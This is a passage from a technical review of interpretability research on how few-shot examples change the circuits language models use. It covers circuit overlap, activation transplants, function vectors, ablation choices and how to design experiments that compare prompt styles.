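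Sun also used Boolean expressions, the task from the CodeLlama experiment. Brackets do not change the value of an expression built only from "not", "True" and "False", but adding them changed the circuit in phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and accuracy fell by 40%. All of these prompts had three demonstrations. A comparison of prompt styles on this task needs the same mix of brackets in both styles, or it will partly measure the effect of the brackets.

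### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were in copying prompts that all had the same layout and no instructions or demonstrations. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits across five models. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than repeated circuits from the same band, by 0.013 to 0.032. The difference was statistically reliable in every model, so someone looking only at edges might conclude that models use different mechanisms for rare and common words.

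To test this, the researchers started with the core of edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found only in one band. If those edges did something special for that band, they should help it more than the others. The measure is

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the edges' own condition}}$$

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. The lowest ratio was 81%, in the smallest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation because the circuits look specialised, but the edges that differ between them help with every kind of word.

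Ablating edges by setting them to zero eliminated the small remaining advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. This gives only limited support, because zeroing left the larger models close to chance, where there was little advantage to detect. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave efficiencies of 94–99%.

Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92.1% right on common words, but circuits for common words got 71.7% right on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. Rai and colleagues treat one-way transfer as a sign that one mechanism includes the other or that the two only partly overlap. They kept all circuits at 5% of the edges, so a difference in size can't explain their results.

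To check whether the method could miss a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one it had memorised. In six models, they confirmed by ablation that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected by chance for circuits of that size, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a clear change of mechanism, although changes in pretrained models may be subtler. It also ignores token positions, so it counts two circuits as identical if they use the same edges at different places in the prompt.

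### Whole components or single edges

The result depends on how finely the researcher tests the circuit. For example, a circuit in the toy model for capitals might include only the edge from head S to MLP layer M. A strict test ablates every other connection out of S. A more lenient test, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, keeps all of S's outgoing connections because S is in the circuit.

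In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% under the strict test and about 97% under the lenient one. The lenient test leaves in many edges that the search had rejected, so an incomplete circuit looks nearly perfect and the differences between circuits disappear. If a few-shot circuit passes such a test on zero-shot prompts, edges outside the circuit might be mostly responsible.

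Li and Subramani show that the choice of unit affects how consistent circuits are across prompts for the same task and how specific they are to that task. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of heads and MLP layers, then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They repeated this with individual neurons in the MLP layers.

| Unit | Share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
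|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components are stable from prompt to prompt, but largely because every task uses the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. This sharing is most pronounced in the two Gemma models, where MLP layers make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers, and a circuit with 10% of the model's components contains about 23, so the circuits for any two tasks could hardly differ.

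Removing a task's neurons damages that task far more than others, but few of those neurons recur from one prompt to the next. Two instruction prompts for the same task would already seem to use different neurons, so finding different neurons after adding examples would be little evidence that the examples changed the mechanism. A component-level comparison would probably show high overlap even if the examples did change it.

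### Reading overlap and transfer together

The overlaps in these studies don't line up with how well the circuits transfer:

| What differs between the prompts | Edge overlap | Do the circuits transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample (copying, Pythia 1.4B) | 0.385 | Yes |
| How common the words are (copying, Pythia 1.4B) | 0.366 | Mostly |
| The variant of the task (Rai and colleagues, medians) | 0.54 | Both ways |
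| | 0.55 | One way |
| | 0.45 | Neither way |
| The rule, in transformers trained on two rules | 0.21 | No |

Prompt variants whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction shared more edges than two interchangeable copying circuits did. The studies used different models and search methods, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But even within Rai and colleagues' data, overlap was practically the same whether circuits transferred both ways or only one way. CodeLlama's overlap of 0.35 is therefore compatible with either one mechanism or two.

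If a circuit found on one prompt style also works on another, that is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap between circuits, but how much better depends on the test. If whole MLP layers count as units, a few-shot circuit may work on zero-shot prompts only because it contains layers that every task needs. Strict tests on single edges are harder to pass this way, and the circuits for additions and for box questions failed them on each other's prompts. Even if a circuit passes a strict test, the two prompt styles could share the edges that carry the query to the answer but differ in how the model works out the task, so neither overlap nor transfer alone can settle whether examples change the mechanism.

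## Moving activations from few-shot runs into zero-shot runs

In circuit comparisons, researchers analyze few-shot and zero-shot runs separately. They can also combine the two by saving some of the model's activations from a prompt with examples and inserting them into a run on a prompt without examples. If the model then performs the task, the inserted activations were enough to start it, and the later layers could complete it without attending to any examples.

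Earlier experiments moved function vectors, the summed average outputs of a few influential attention heads, from few-shot runs into zero-shot runs. These experiments showed that a transplant can succeed, but not which later components respond to it. Wessel transplanted the stages of a known circuit separately, and so could test what each one contributes.

### Completing a triple in three stages

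Here is an invented prompt in the format of Wessel's task:

```
lamp^river^lamp
seven^coat^seven
duck^glass^
```

The answer is "duck", because the third word of each triple repeats the first. Researchers call this rule ABA. Under the other rule, ABB, the third word repeats the second. The words are random, so the model can't rely on which words usually go together.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced this task in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which gets 95% right after two examples. (They are a different team from the one that described lexical task heads.) They found three groups of attention heads:

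1. Abstraction heads work in early layers. At the second "lamp", they attend back to the first "lamp" and record that the word here has role A, whatever the word is.
2. Symbolic induction heads work in middle layers, at the final caret. They attend to the third word of each finished triple, pick up its role, and signal that an A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads work in later layers, also at the final caret. They attend to the word with role A in the unfinished triple and copy "duck" to the output.

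To find the heads that carry roles, the researchers swapped the first two words of every triple, which gives "river^lamp^lamp", "coat^seven^seven" and "glass^duck^". This is an ABB prompt, and its answer is still "duck". If a head carries only the word "duck", patching it from one prompt to the other changes nothing. If it carries role B, patching it into the original prompt should produce "glass", which is the right answer to neither prompt. A head's score is the resulting change in the logit difference:

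$$s = \big[\ell^{*}(\text{glass}) - \ell^{*}(\text{duck})\big] - \big[\ell(\text{glass}) - \ell(\text{duck})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit in the original run and $\ell^{*}$ is the same logit after patching. To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule and swapped only the two words of the query.

Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one group soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only after nearly all heads were gone. The scores for symbolic induction were almost unrelated to those for ordinary induction heads (a correlation of 0.13) but closely matched those for function vector heads (0.82). The middle stage, symbolic induction, therefore seems to consist largely of the heads that produce function vectors.

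A network can learn the task without developing this circuit. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on the same two rules. These models also formed abstraction heads but had no separate induction and retrieval heads. Instead, the later layers rotated the residual stream so that the right word of the query ended up where the output layer could use it.

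### From one example to ten

Wessel studied Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, small models that are useful here because they need more examples. On ABA prompts, Gemma gets 17% right after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. As accuracy rises, new attention heads might join the circuit, a whole stage might become active, or the model might change its strategy.

In Gemma and Llama, none of these seems to happen. Four of the five top induction heads stay in the top five at one, two, four and ten examples. Meanwhile, their scores grow. The table gives the score of each model's leading induction head, averaged over both rules:

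| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 1.40 | 2.73 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.47 | 2.55 | 4.60 | 6.39 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 2.20 | 3.51 | 2.59 | 1.67 |

The largest increase was eightfold, for Gemma's leading head on ABB prompts alone. In Llama, a different head ranked first with one example in the prompt, scoring 1.81, but the two heads had swapped ranks by the second example.

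Qwen doesn't fit this pattern well. Its leading induction head has less effect with ten examples than with one, and is the only induction head that stays in the top five throughout. Wessel attributes this to reranking among the leading heads, and notes that the effect seems to spread over more heads as examples accumulate. If that is right, "the same heads, only stronger" describes Qwen's induction stage poorly. Qwen's leading retrieval heads behave more like those of the other models.

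Wessel also tested Gemma on letter puzzles, such as continuing "d e" given that "a b c" becomes "a b d". The same induction head and retrieval head ranked highest, and their scores rose with the number of examples. The abstraction heads were mostly different. The induction and retrieval stages may therefore serve several tasks, while the earlier abstraction stage may depend more on the kind of pattern in the examples.

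These rankings can't extend to zero-shot prompts, because the scores measure the effect of replacing one rule with the other, and a query without examples contains neither rule. The scores also miss any head that does the same thing under both rules.

### Transplants into a bare query

To test the circuit without examples, Wessel gave the model only an unfinished triple, such as "duck^glass^". The abstraction heads write to the third words of finished triples, which this prompt lacks, so Wessel could transplant only the other two stages. In Gemma, these stages consist of 7 induction heads and 9 retrieval heads, out of 208 heads in total. Wessel took their outputs at the last position of a ten-shot prompt and inserted them, without amplification, at the last position of the unfinished triple.

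The ten-shot prompt is called the donor, and it normally ended in the same two words as the bare query. As a control, Wessel also took the induction heads' outputs from donors that followed the same rule with entirely different words. The table shows accuracy on bare queries in percent:

| Model and rule | No transplant | Induction heads | Induction heads, different words | Retrieval heads | Both groups |
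|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ABA | 1.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 |
| Gemma, ABB | 7.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 72.5 |
| Llama, ABA | 2.5 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama, ABB | 1.0 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 45.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen, ABA | 0.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 44.0 |
| Qwen, ABB | 2.5 | 51.5 | 26.5 | 60.0 | 85.0 |

Transplanting the same number of other heads did almost nothing. For Gemma on ABA, accuracy was 0.5%.

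The main result is the increase from 1% to 56%, but some of it may occur because the moved activations already contain the answer. If the donor ends in "duck^glass^", its retrieval heads have already copied "duck", and their outputs carry that word into the zero-shot run. Wessel argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's retrieval heads alone reach only 18% on ABA. That is reasonable for this row, but in the other five rows the retrieval heads alone do better than the induction heads alone.

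The control with different words avoids the problem. Neither "duck" nor "glass" occurs in the donor, so the induction heads can pass on the rule but not the answer. Accuracy still rises to 23% in Gemma and to about 38% in Llama, where using different words makes almost no difference. In Qwen, the signal seems to depend more on the particular words, and it hardly works on ABA. These figures are lower than 56%, but they are better evidence that a rule learned from examples can guide a run without examples.

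Transplanting activations works because the retrieval heads attend to the two words of the query, which are present with or without examples, and need only a signal indicating which one to copy. Examples don't change the model's weights, so the circuit exists without them. The transplants also show that its last stage can work without access to the examples.

Wessel also transplanted all three stages into prompts with one example. In Gemma, this raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on ABA and from 57% to 93% on ABB. The retrieval heads alone raised ABA accuracy to 67%. Gemma reaches 99% with ten real examples, and Wessel takes the transplant's shortfall as a sign that it doesn't simply supply the answer. However, the transplant might supply the answer and still fall short, because the signal from a few heads may be too weak to determine the output every time.

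### A function vector at twenty-five times its size

In another experiment, Wessel built a function vector for each rule from the outputs of 29 of Gemma's heads, averaged over many ten-shot prompts. The prompts had different words, so the average can't contain the answer to a particular query. Wessel multiplied the vector by 25, added it to the residual stream at layer 12 of a run on a bare query, and repeated the run with one of the later stages disabled.

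| Condition | Accuracy, ABA | Accuracy, ABB |
|---|---|---|
| Bare query | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

The vector can replace the induction heads entirely for ABB and partly for ABA, but it helps little without the retrieval heads. This is consistent with the transplants, where a signal about the rule also depends on later heads to find the word. Wessel didn't remove nine unrelated heads for comparison, so general damage could explain part of the drop, though probably not most of it.

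The multiplier is a concern. Without it, the vector achieves almost nothing:

| Multiplier | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ABA | 2% | 22% | 55% | 86% | 84.5% | 21.5% |

Part of this may be due to a difference in scale, because Gemma 2 models rescale the output of each attention layer before adding it to the residual stream, and Wessel computed the vector before that step. The vector is also added at a single layer, while the heads normally write at several. Still, an addition this large could put the later layers in a state they never reach on an ordinary prompt.

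*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily patching can produce activations outside the model's natural range. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius $r$. If a patch combines the horizontal coordinate of one with the vertical coordinate of another, the result can lie as far as $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if the patched activation triggers a pathway the model doesn't normally use, particularly when that pathway gives the answer the researcher was hoping for.

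*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes cases in language models where a normally dormant pathway contributed to the effect of patching one direction of an activation. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) counters that the same thing happens with ordinary activation patches, and that there is nothing wrong with it.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to measure how often interventions succeed through hidden pathways. They developed a test for this using four language models in which they had planted such pathways, so they knew which interventions relied on them. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successful standard interventions depended on neurons operating outside their usual range. But the test only works if individual neurons leave that range. When they did, it caught 80–94% of the successes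 that relied on hidden pathways. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it caught at most 2.6%.

Liu and Chen's check is somewhat reassuring about transplants of unamplified head outputs, but less so about a vector multiplied by 25, because its interventions went no higher than a factor of five. The 23% and 38% from unamplified induction heads are therefore more informative about the model's normal mechanisms than the 86%.

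### How examples add up

Other researchers have asked what each example contributes to the signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took the function vector from a single prompt and compared it with vectors for the individual examples. To get the vector $v_i$ for example $i$, they blocked the last position from attending to any other example. The vector for the whole prompt turned out to be close to a weighted sum:

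$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i$$

In Gemma 2-2B, with three to ten examples, the cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the real vector averaged at least 0.925. Inserting the weighted sum into queries without examples produced most of the real vector's effect. Each example therefore seems to supply its own version of the task signal, and the heads combine them.

Some examples contribute more to the function vector than others. Wang and colleagues built prompts for the past-tense task in which only three of ten examples were unambiguous. When they stopped the examples from exchanging information, those three received 32% of the function vector heads' attention to examples, about an equal share. In the normal model, they received 61%. This shift in attention improved the vectors more than changes in what the heads copied from each example did.

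A weighted sum doesn't necessarily grow with the number of examples, because ten examples share the attention that three had. The signal can still get stronger if the heads shift attention to the examples from other parts of the prompt, or if the examples make one another clearer. Otherwise, more examples mainly average out the peculiarities of each one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could be why accuracy levels off, since later examples mostly repeat a signal the vector already contains.

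### Examples as a filter

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* that the activation at the last position contains information for many tasks, and that examples remove what the current task doesn't need. Without examples, a model given "Donald Trump, label:" may answer "President" when the intended task is to state the person's gender.

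To test this, they inserted a filter into runs on bare queries. The filter compresses the activation from its full size (2,048 dimensions in Llama 3.2-1B) to far fewer dimensions, then expands it again. Even two dimensions raised accuracy on film reviews well above its near-zero starting point. But the researchers trained the filter on the correct answers, and it does more than remove information. When they retrained only its second half, the model answered "A" and "B" instead of "positive" and "negative". So the activation from the bare query evidently contained the review's sentiment, but it is less clear that removing everything else would have been enough to get an answer.

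In ordinary few-shot runs, the activations for different reviews came to differ mainly along the directions the filter had kept. Cho and colleagues identified heads that contribute to this and set their outputs to zero. This lowered Llama 3.2-1B's average accuracy on six tasks from 71% to 55%, while zeroing random heads lowered it to 67%. When the correct label didn't appear in any example, so the model couldn't copy it, zeroing the identified heads lowered accuracy from 15% to 1%. The effect was weaker in some other models, and in one version of Qwen 2.5 with ordinary examples, it was no larger than chance would explain.

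Cho and colleagues also replaced the examples with an instruction. This clearly raised accuracy, yet the activations at the last position looked almost the same as for a bare query. They conclude that instructions work through a different mechanism from examples. However, their measures only describe how the activations for many queries are spread out at one position, and an instruction might affect later heads without changing that spread. They removed heads only from prompts with examples, so we don't know whether the same heads matter for instruction prompts.

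The account is also limited because no filter improved on the bare query for naming capitals, although one did for naming a person's profession. Cho and colleagues explain that many people share a profession, so the model can discard what distinguishes them, whereas each country has its own capital.

### Examples as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, leave out the model's components and describe only its behaviour. They treat each example as evidence for one way of answering. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers in that way, then

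$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $b$ is the model's initial leaning. The factor $\gamma$ determines how much the examples count, and a positive $\alpha$ makes each one count for less than the one before. The term $a\,m$ is the effect of adding a steering vector, which pushes the activations towards a concept, at strength $m$.

With $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering, the probability is 2% without examples, 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. Each further example adds less evidence, but the behaviour seems to change abruptly around the sixteenth. If a steering vector adds 2 to the total, the probability reaches 50% after 4 examples instead of 16.

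The researchers fitted this formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist, would give. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

Wessel's accuracies for Gemma on ABA roughly follow the same pattern. If we treat them as probabilities, one example adds about 3 to the log odds of the bare query, four add about 7, and ten add about 9. These are only four data points, and near 0% and 100% a small error in accuracy changes the log odds a lot.

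The formula may also explain why an inserted vector can stand in for examples, since both add to the same total. But it holds only for moderate steering strengths, which is another reason to be careful with large multipliers. Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering vectors extracted from prompts with several examples worked less well than vectors of the same length from a single query. This result, which they can't yet explain, counts against the idea that more examples produce a better signal.

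### Predictions for longer prompts

| Account | What changes as examples are added |
|---|---|
| Amplification (Wessel) | The same heads have a growing effect on the answer |
| Addition (Wang and colleagues) | More versions of the task signal enter a weighted sum, and later ones are increasingly redundant |
| Removal (Cho and colleagues) | Differences between queries that don't matter for the task shrink, until accuracy levels off |
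| Evidence (Bigelow and colleagues) | The log odds rise in ever smaller steps, so the behaviour changes quickly near the halfway point and then settles |

All four accounts are compatible with accuracy that rises and then levels off, so we can't use an accuracy curve to choose between them. They may also all be right, because they describe different things: individual heads, the vector those heads produce, the spread of the activations, and the final behaviour. In Gemma, for example, a sum of vectors could make the leading heads more effective, and the model's behaviour could then look like the accumulation of evidence.

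The decline of Qwen's leading induction head counts against a simple version of the amplification account, but not against the evidence account, because the latter doesn't depend on which heads perform the task.

The accounts also lead to different expectations about instructions. Wessel suggests that examples and function vectors feed the same latent circuit, so one would naturally expect instructions to feed it too. Cho and colleagues' result suggests that instructions skip at least one step that examples trigger. However, Cho and colleagues studied text classification, while Wessel studied word repetition.

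### Usable and used circuits

Wessel claims that examples amplify a latent circuit. The evidence supports "latent" well for the retrieval stage, which responds to a suitable signal even when the prompt has no examples. "Amplify" describes Gemma and Llama well between one example and ten. It fits the step from zero to one less well, because there is no rule to amplify until the first example introduces one.

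The transplants show that the circuit is usable without examples, because the model gives the right answer once a researcher supplies the missing signal. They can't show that the model relies on this circuit when a zero-shot prompt succeeds by itself. The bare query fails in these experiments, so there is no successful zero-shot run to explain.

An instruction such as "Repeat the first word of the pair" would provide the rule without examples. The model might follow it using the same retrieval heads, or it might copy the word in some other way. Other ways exist in Li and Webb's small networks. In one of their settings, the models solved new problems, but replacing the role signal with that of the other rule changed only 5% of the answers. After much longer training, the same replacement changed far more of them, so a network can give correct answers well before it uses the mechanism a researcher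 is testing for.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that an inserted task vector acts like a single representative demonstration. If so, a zero-shot prompt with an inserted task vector is in effect a one-shot prompt, and a successful transplant may be better evidence about few-shot prompting than about zero-shot prompting.

The same limit applies to lexical task heads. Yang and colleagues repaired some failed prompts by inserting amplified outputs of these heads from successful ones, but this experiment also covered only prompts that the model had got wrong. To find out whether a successful instruction run uses Wessel's circuit, someone would have to remove the retrieval heads while the model follows a written version of the rule.

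## How to separate mechanism from prompt format in an experiment

Adding examples to a prompt makes it longer, moves the query to a later position, introduces new words and often raises accuracy. Any of these changes can alter which components a researcher finds, even if the model produces the answer the same way. To isolate the effect of the examples, an experiment has to hold these other differences constant or measure them separately.

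The table lists ten steps in the order a researcher would take them. No published study seems to have combined all ten. "Published" means that at least one study has used the step. "Inferred" means that the step follows from weaknesses in earlier experiments, but nobody seems to have tried it.

| Step | Confound it removes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the exact zero-shot prompt | One prompt specifies the task and the other doesn't | Published |
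| 2. Cross examples with an instruction in one fixed template | Wording and layout change along with the examples | Published in part |
| 3. Add control prefixes | Any extra text might have the same effect | Published for accuracy, inferred for circuits |
| 4. Compare token positions that both prompts have | Some components act only on the extra tokens | Published method, inferred use |
| 5. Corrupt both prompts in the same way | The two contrasts remove different information | Published for single prompts, inferred for comparing styles |
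| 6. Keep items that the model gets right with both prompts | A success differs from a failure | Inferred |
| 7. Fix the ablation, the measure and the circuit size | The method itself changes the circuit | Published |
| 8. Repeat the search within each style | Samples and wordings vary | Published |
| 9. Compare the overlap with suitable baselines | Unrelated circuits also overlap | Published in part |
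| 10. Run each circuit on the other style and exchange activations | Different edges can do the same job | Published separately, inferred as a pair |

### Prompts that differ only in the examples

Crossing examples with an instruction gives four prompts, all of which end in the same way:

| | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Egypt: | Chile: Santiago; France: Paris; Egypt: |
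| Instruction | Give the capital city of each country. Egypt: | Give the capital city of each country. Chile: Santiago; France: Paris; Egypt: |

The template shouldn't reveal the task, as "Country: Egypt; Capital:" would. In the bottom row, both prompts specify the task and only the examples differ. Comparing the instruction alone with the examples alone instead tests whether two ways of specifying a task lead to the same mechanism.

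All four prompts together show whether the effect of examples depends on the instruction. If $E$ is a head's effect on the answer, the interaction is

$$I = (E_{\text{both}} - E_{\text{instruction}}) - (E_{\text{examples}} - E_{\text{neither}})$$

Suppose a head has no effect after the bare query and an effect of 2 after each of the other prompts. Then $I = (2-2)-(2-0) = -2$, which suggests that either examples or an instruction can activate the head, and that adding the other has no further effect. A researcher who tested only the bottom row would conclude that examples don't affect this head.

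Control prefixes go where the examples would be. They differ in how much of the real examples they preserve:

| Prefix | Example | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | lamp: river; seven: coat | The layout and roughly the length | Countries, capitals and the link between them |
| Random labels | Chile: Paris; France: Santiago | Also the words, and which of them are inputs | The correct pairing |
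| Scrambled | Paris: Santiago; France: Chile | The length, the words and the query's position | The pairing, and which words are inputs |

If an attention head responds as strongly to an unrelated pair like "lamp: river" as to "Chile: Santiago", it is probably responding to the layout. Controls with unrelated pairs are worth running both with and without an instruction. They mostly produce failures without one, but with one the model may still name the right capital, so the researcher can extract a circuit from a successful run.

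### What a scrambled prefix can separate

In an appendix, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a scrambled prefix on a short copying task. The query consisted of four random words followed by the first two again, so the correct next word was the third. The query came after either nothing, two complete sequences of the same kind, or the same two sequences with their words in random order. The separators stayed in place, so the two prefixes had the same words and length, and the query began at the same position after each.

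The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the study's six groups of words.

| Model | No prefix | Two examples | Scrambled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 27 | 27 |
| Pythia 160M | 51 | 71 | 54 |
| Pythia 410M | 75 | 92 | 49 |
| Pythia 1B | 83 | 89 | 45 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 79 | 97 | 59 |

In the smallest model, scrambled examples helped as much as real ones, so the gain can't come from the structure of the examples. In the other four models, real examples helped more than scrambled ones, and length, vocabulary and position can't explain that difference.

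But the scrambled prefix itself hurts performance. In the 410-million-parameter model, real examples beat it by 43 points but beat no prefix by only 17, so the scrambled prefix does 26 points worse than no prefix. A likely reason is that words still recur in the scrambled prefix but different words follow them, which would make the model rely less on repetition to predict the next word. As Bayat Makou and colleagues note, the control can't separate the benefit of coherent examples from the harm of incoherent ones.

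A second control prefix of the same length, such as ordinary prose, would help. If the two controls give different results, at least one has an effect of its own, and the researcher shouldn't simply subtract either from the few-shot result.

The query in this task begins to repeat itself, so it specifies the task even without examples. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried queries without this repetition, so that only the examples showed what to do. Accuracy was then 16% or lower in the four smaller models, too low for a circuit search. They extracted no circuits from the easier version either, because a trial run suggested that few-shot prompts would roughly double the computing cost. The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether real or scrambled examples change the circuit.

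### Token positions

Most automatic searches give each edge a single score for the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. If an edge scores 100 at one token and −100 at another, the sum is zero and the search discards an important edge. An edge with small effects at many tokens can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

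They measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. Cancellation replaced 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while using different subsets of the data replaced only 3.9%. The figures for overestimation were similar. Both problems may be worse with few-shot prompts because there are more tokens to sum over.

Their method scores each edge separately at each position. It estimates the effect of patching an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

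$$g(e) \approx (z_u^{*} - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the real prompt, $z_u^{*}$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is how steeply the measure $M$ changes with the input to $v$. The method also scores the links through which an attention head moves information between positions. For each link, it replaces the key, value or search vector at one position, recalculates the head's output and estimates the effect of the change.

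Comparing prompts of different lengths takes an additional step, because the fifth token of one prompt may not correspond to the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject of a sentence, and then add up the scores within each span. The resulting circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones but had far fewer edges.

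The span labels "instruction", "examples", "query" and "final colon" might cover all four prompts in the design above. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so the instruction must always come first. Haklay and colleagues permit empty spans, so prompts without examples would fit. They didn't apply the method to few-shot prompts, so this use is an extrapolation.

The researcher can then compare edges at the query and the final colon, which appear in every prompt, and report edges from the examples separately, since a zero-shot circuit can't have them. For task identification, it is more useful to test whether the same heads write the same signal to the shared positions, regardless of where they read it from.

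### Two corruptions of one prompt

Patching detects only what differs between two prompts, so the researcher changes the query to study how the model finds the answer, or changes the task information and keeps the query the same to study how the model identifies the task.

| Version | Few-shot prompt | Instruction prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Chile: Santiago; France: Paris; Egypt: | Give the capital city of each country. Egypt: | Cairo |
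| Query changed | Chile: Santiago; France: Paris; Japan: | Give the capital city of each country. Japan: | Tokyo |
| Task changed | Chile: peso; France: euro; Egypt: | Give the currency of each country. Egypt: | pound |

Each change means the same thing in both prompt styles, unlike the shuffled answers and uninformative instructions that Davidson and colleagues had to compare. As in the toy model, either change will also reveal the components that combine the country with the relation.

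Changing both the country and the task at once makes single components harder to find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an AND gate, which needs both of its inputs. If the original prompt asks for Egypt's capital and the corrupted prompt asks for Japan's currency, restoring only the country should give "pound" and restoring only the task should give "Tokyo". Neither gives "Cairo", so checking only for "Cairo" could miss both components. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for finding components and broad ones for confirming that a circuit is complete.

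As with the lexical task heads, a head that signals only "a city" would also respond when the task changes from capital to currency. A second contrast, between a country's capital and its largest port, is worth adding because both answers are cities.

Haklay and colleagues had a similar problem in a task on gender bias. Each contrast would have isolated only one part of the circuit, so they used average activations over four types of prompt instead. That is reasonable for finding one complete circuit, but it would mix up identification and execution in a comparison of prompt styles.

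### Items the model gets right

The comparison should use countries for which the model answers correctly with both prompt styles. Otherwise it may measure the difference between success and failure. Yao and colleagues may have had this problem, because they chose sentences that the model completed correctly only after a demonstration. For the design above, the model also has to answer the corrupted versions correctly. If it can't name Egypt's currency, changing the task gives no clear alternative answer.

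This restriction leaves the easier countries, so the experiment will miss any new mechanism that examples bring in only for difficult items. The items that the model gets right only with examples are therefore worth analyzing separately, though this analysis can't isolate the effect of the examples as cleanly.

A model can also answer correctly after both prompts but with different confidence. "Cairo" may lead the next candidate by 5 logits after examples and by 1 after an instruction. Faithfulness here is the circuit's lead divided by the full model's lead, so the same absolute error lowers it more when the model's lead is small. A circuit whose lead is half a logit too small would have a faithfulness of 0.9 after the examples and 0.5 after the instruction.

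On one prompt in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit was 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1, while that of a larger circuit was about 80 away. They traced such extreme scores mainly to prompts on which the model's own effect is close to zero. Papers that compare prompt styles should therefore report the gap in logits as well as the faithfulness ratio.

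### How the method changes the circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what replacement value to use and which token positions to cover. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same choices. The original test of the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Other reasonable combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below zero for the same circuit.

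One of their examples is a tiny transformer whose program is known. It calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter x, and one of its edges carries only the position of each token. Setting that edge to zero destroys information the program needs, so by this test the edge belongs to the circuit. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because token positions are the same in every prompt, so this second test leaves the edge out of the circuit.

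Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Either kind of ablation can be right, but a few-shot circuit found with one kind and a zero-shot circuit found with the other are answers to different questions.

Even the order of averaging affects the score. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages than when they divided one average by the other.

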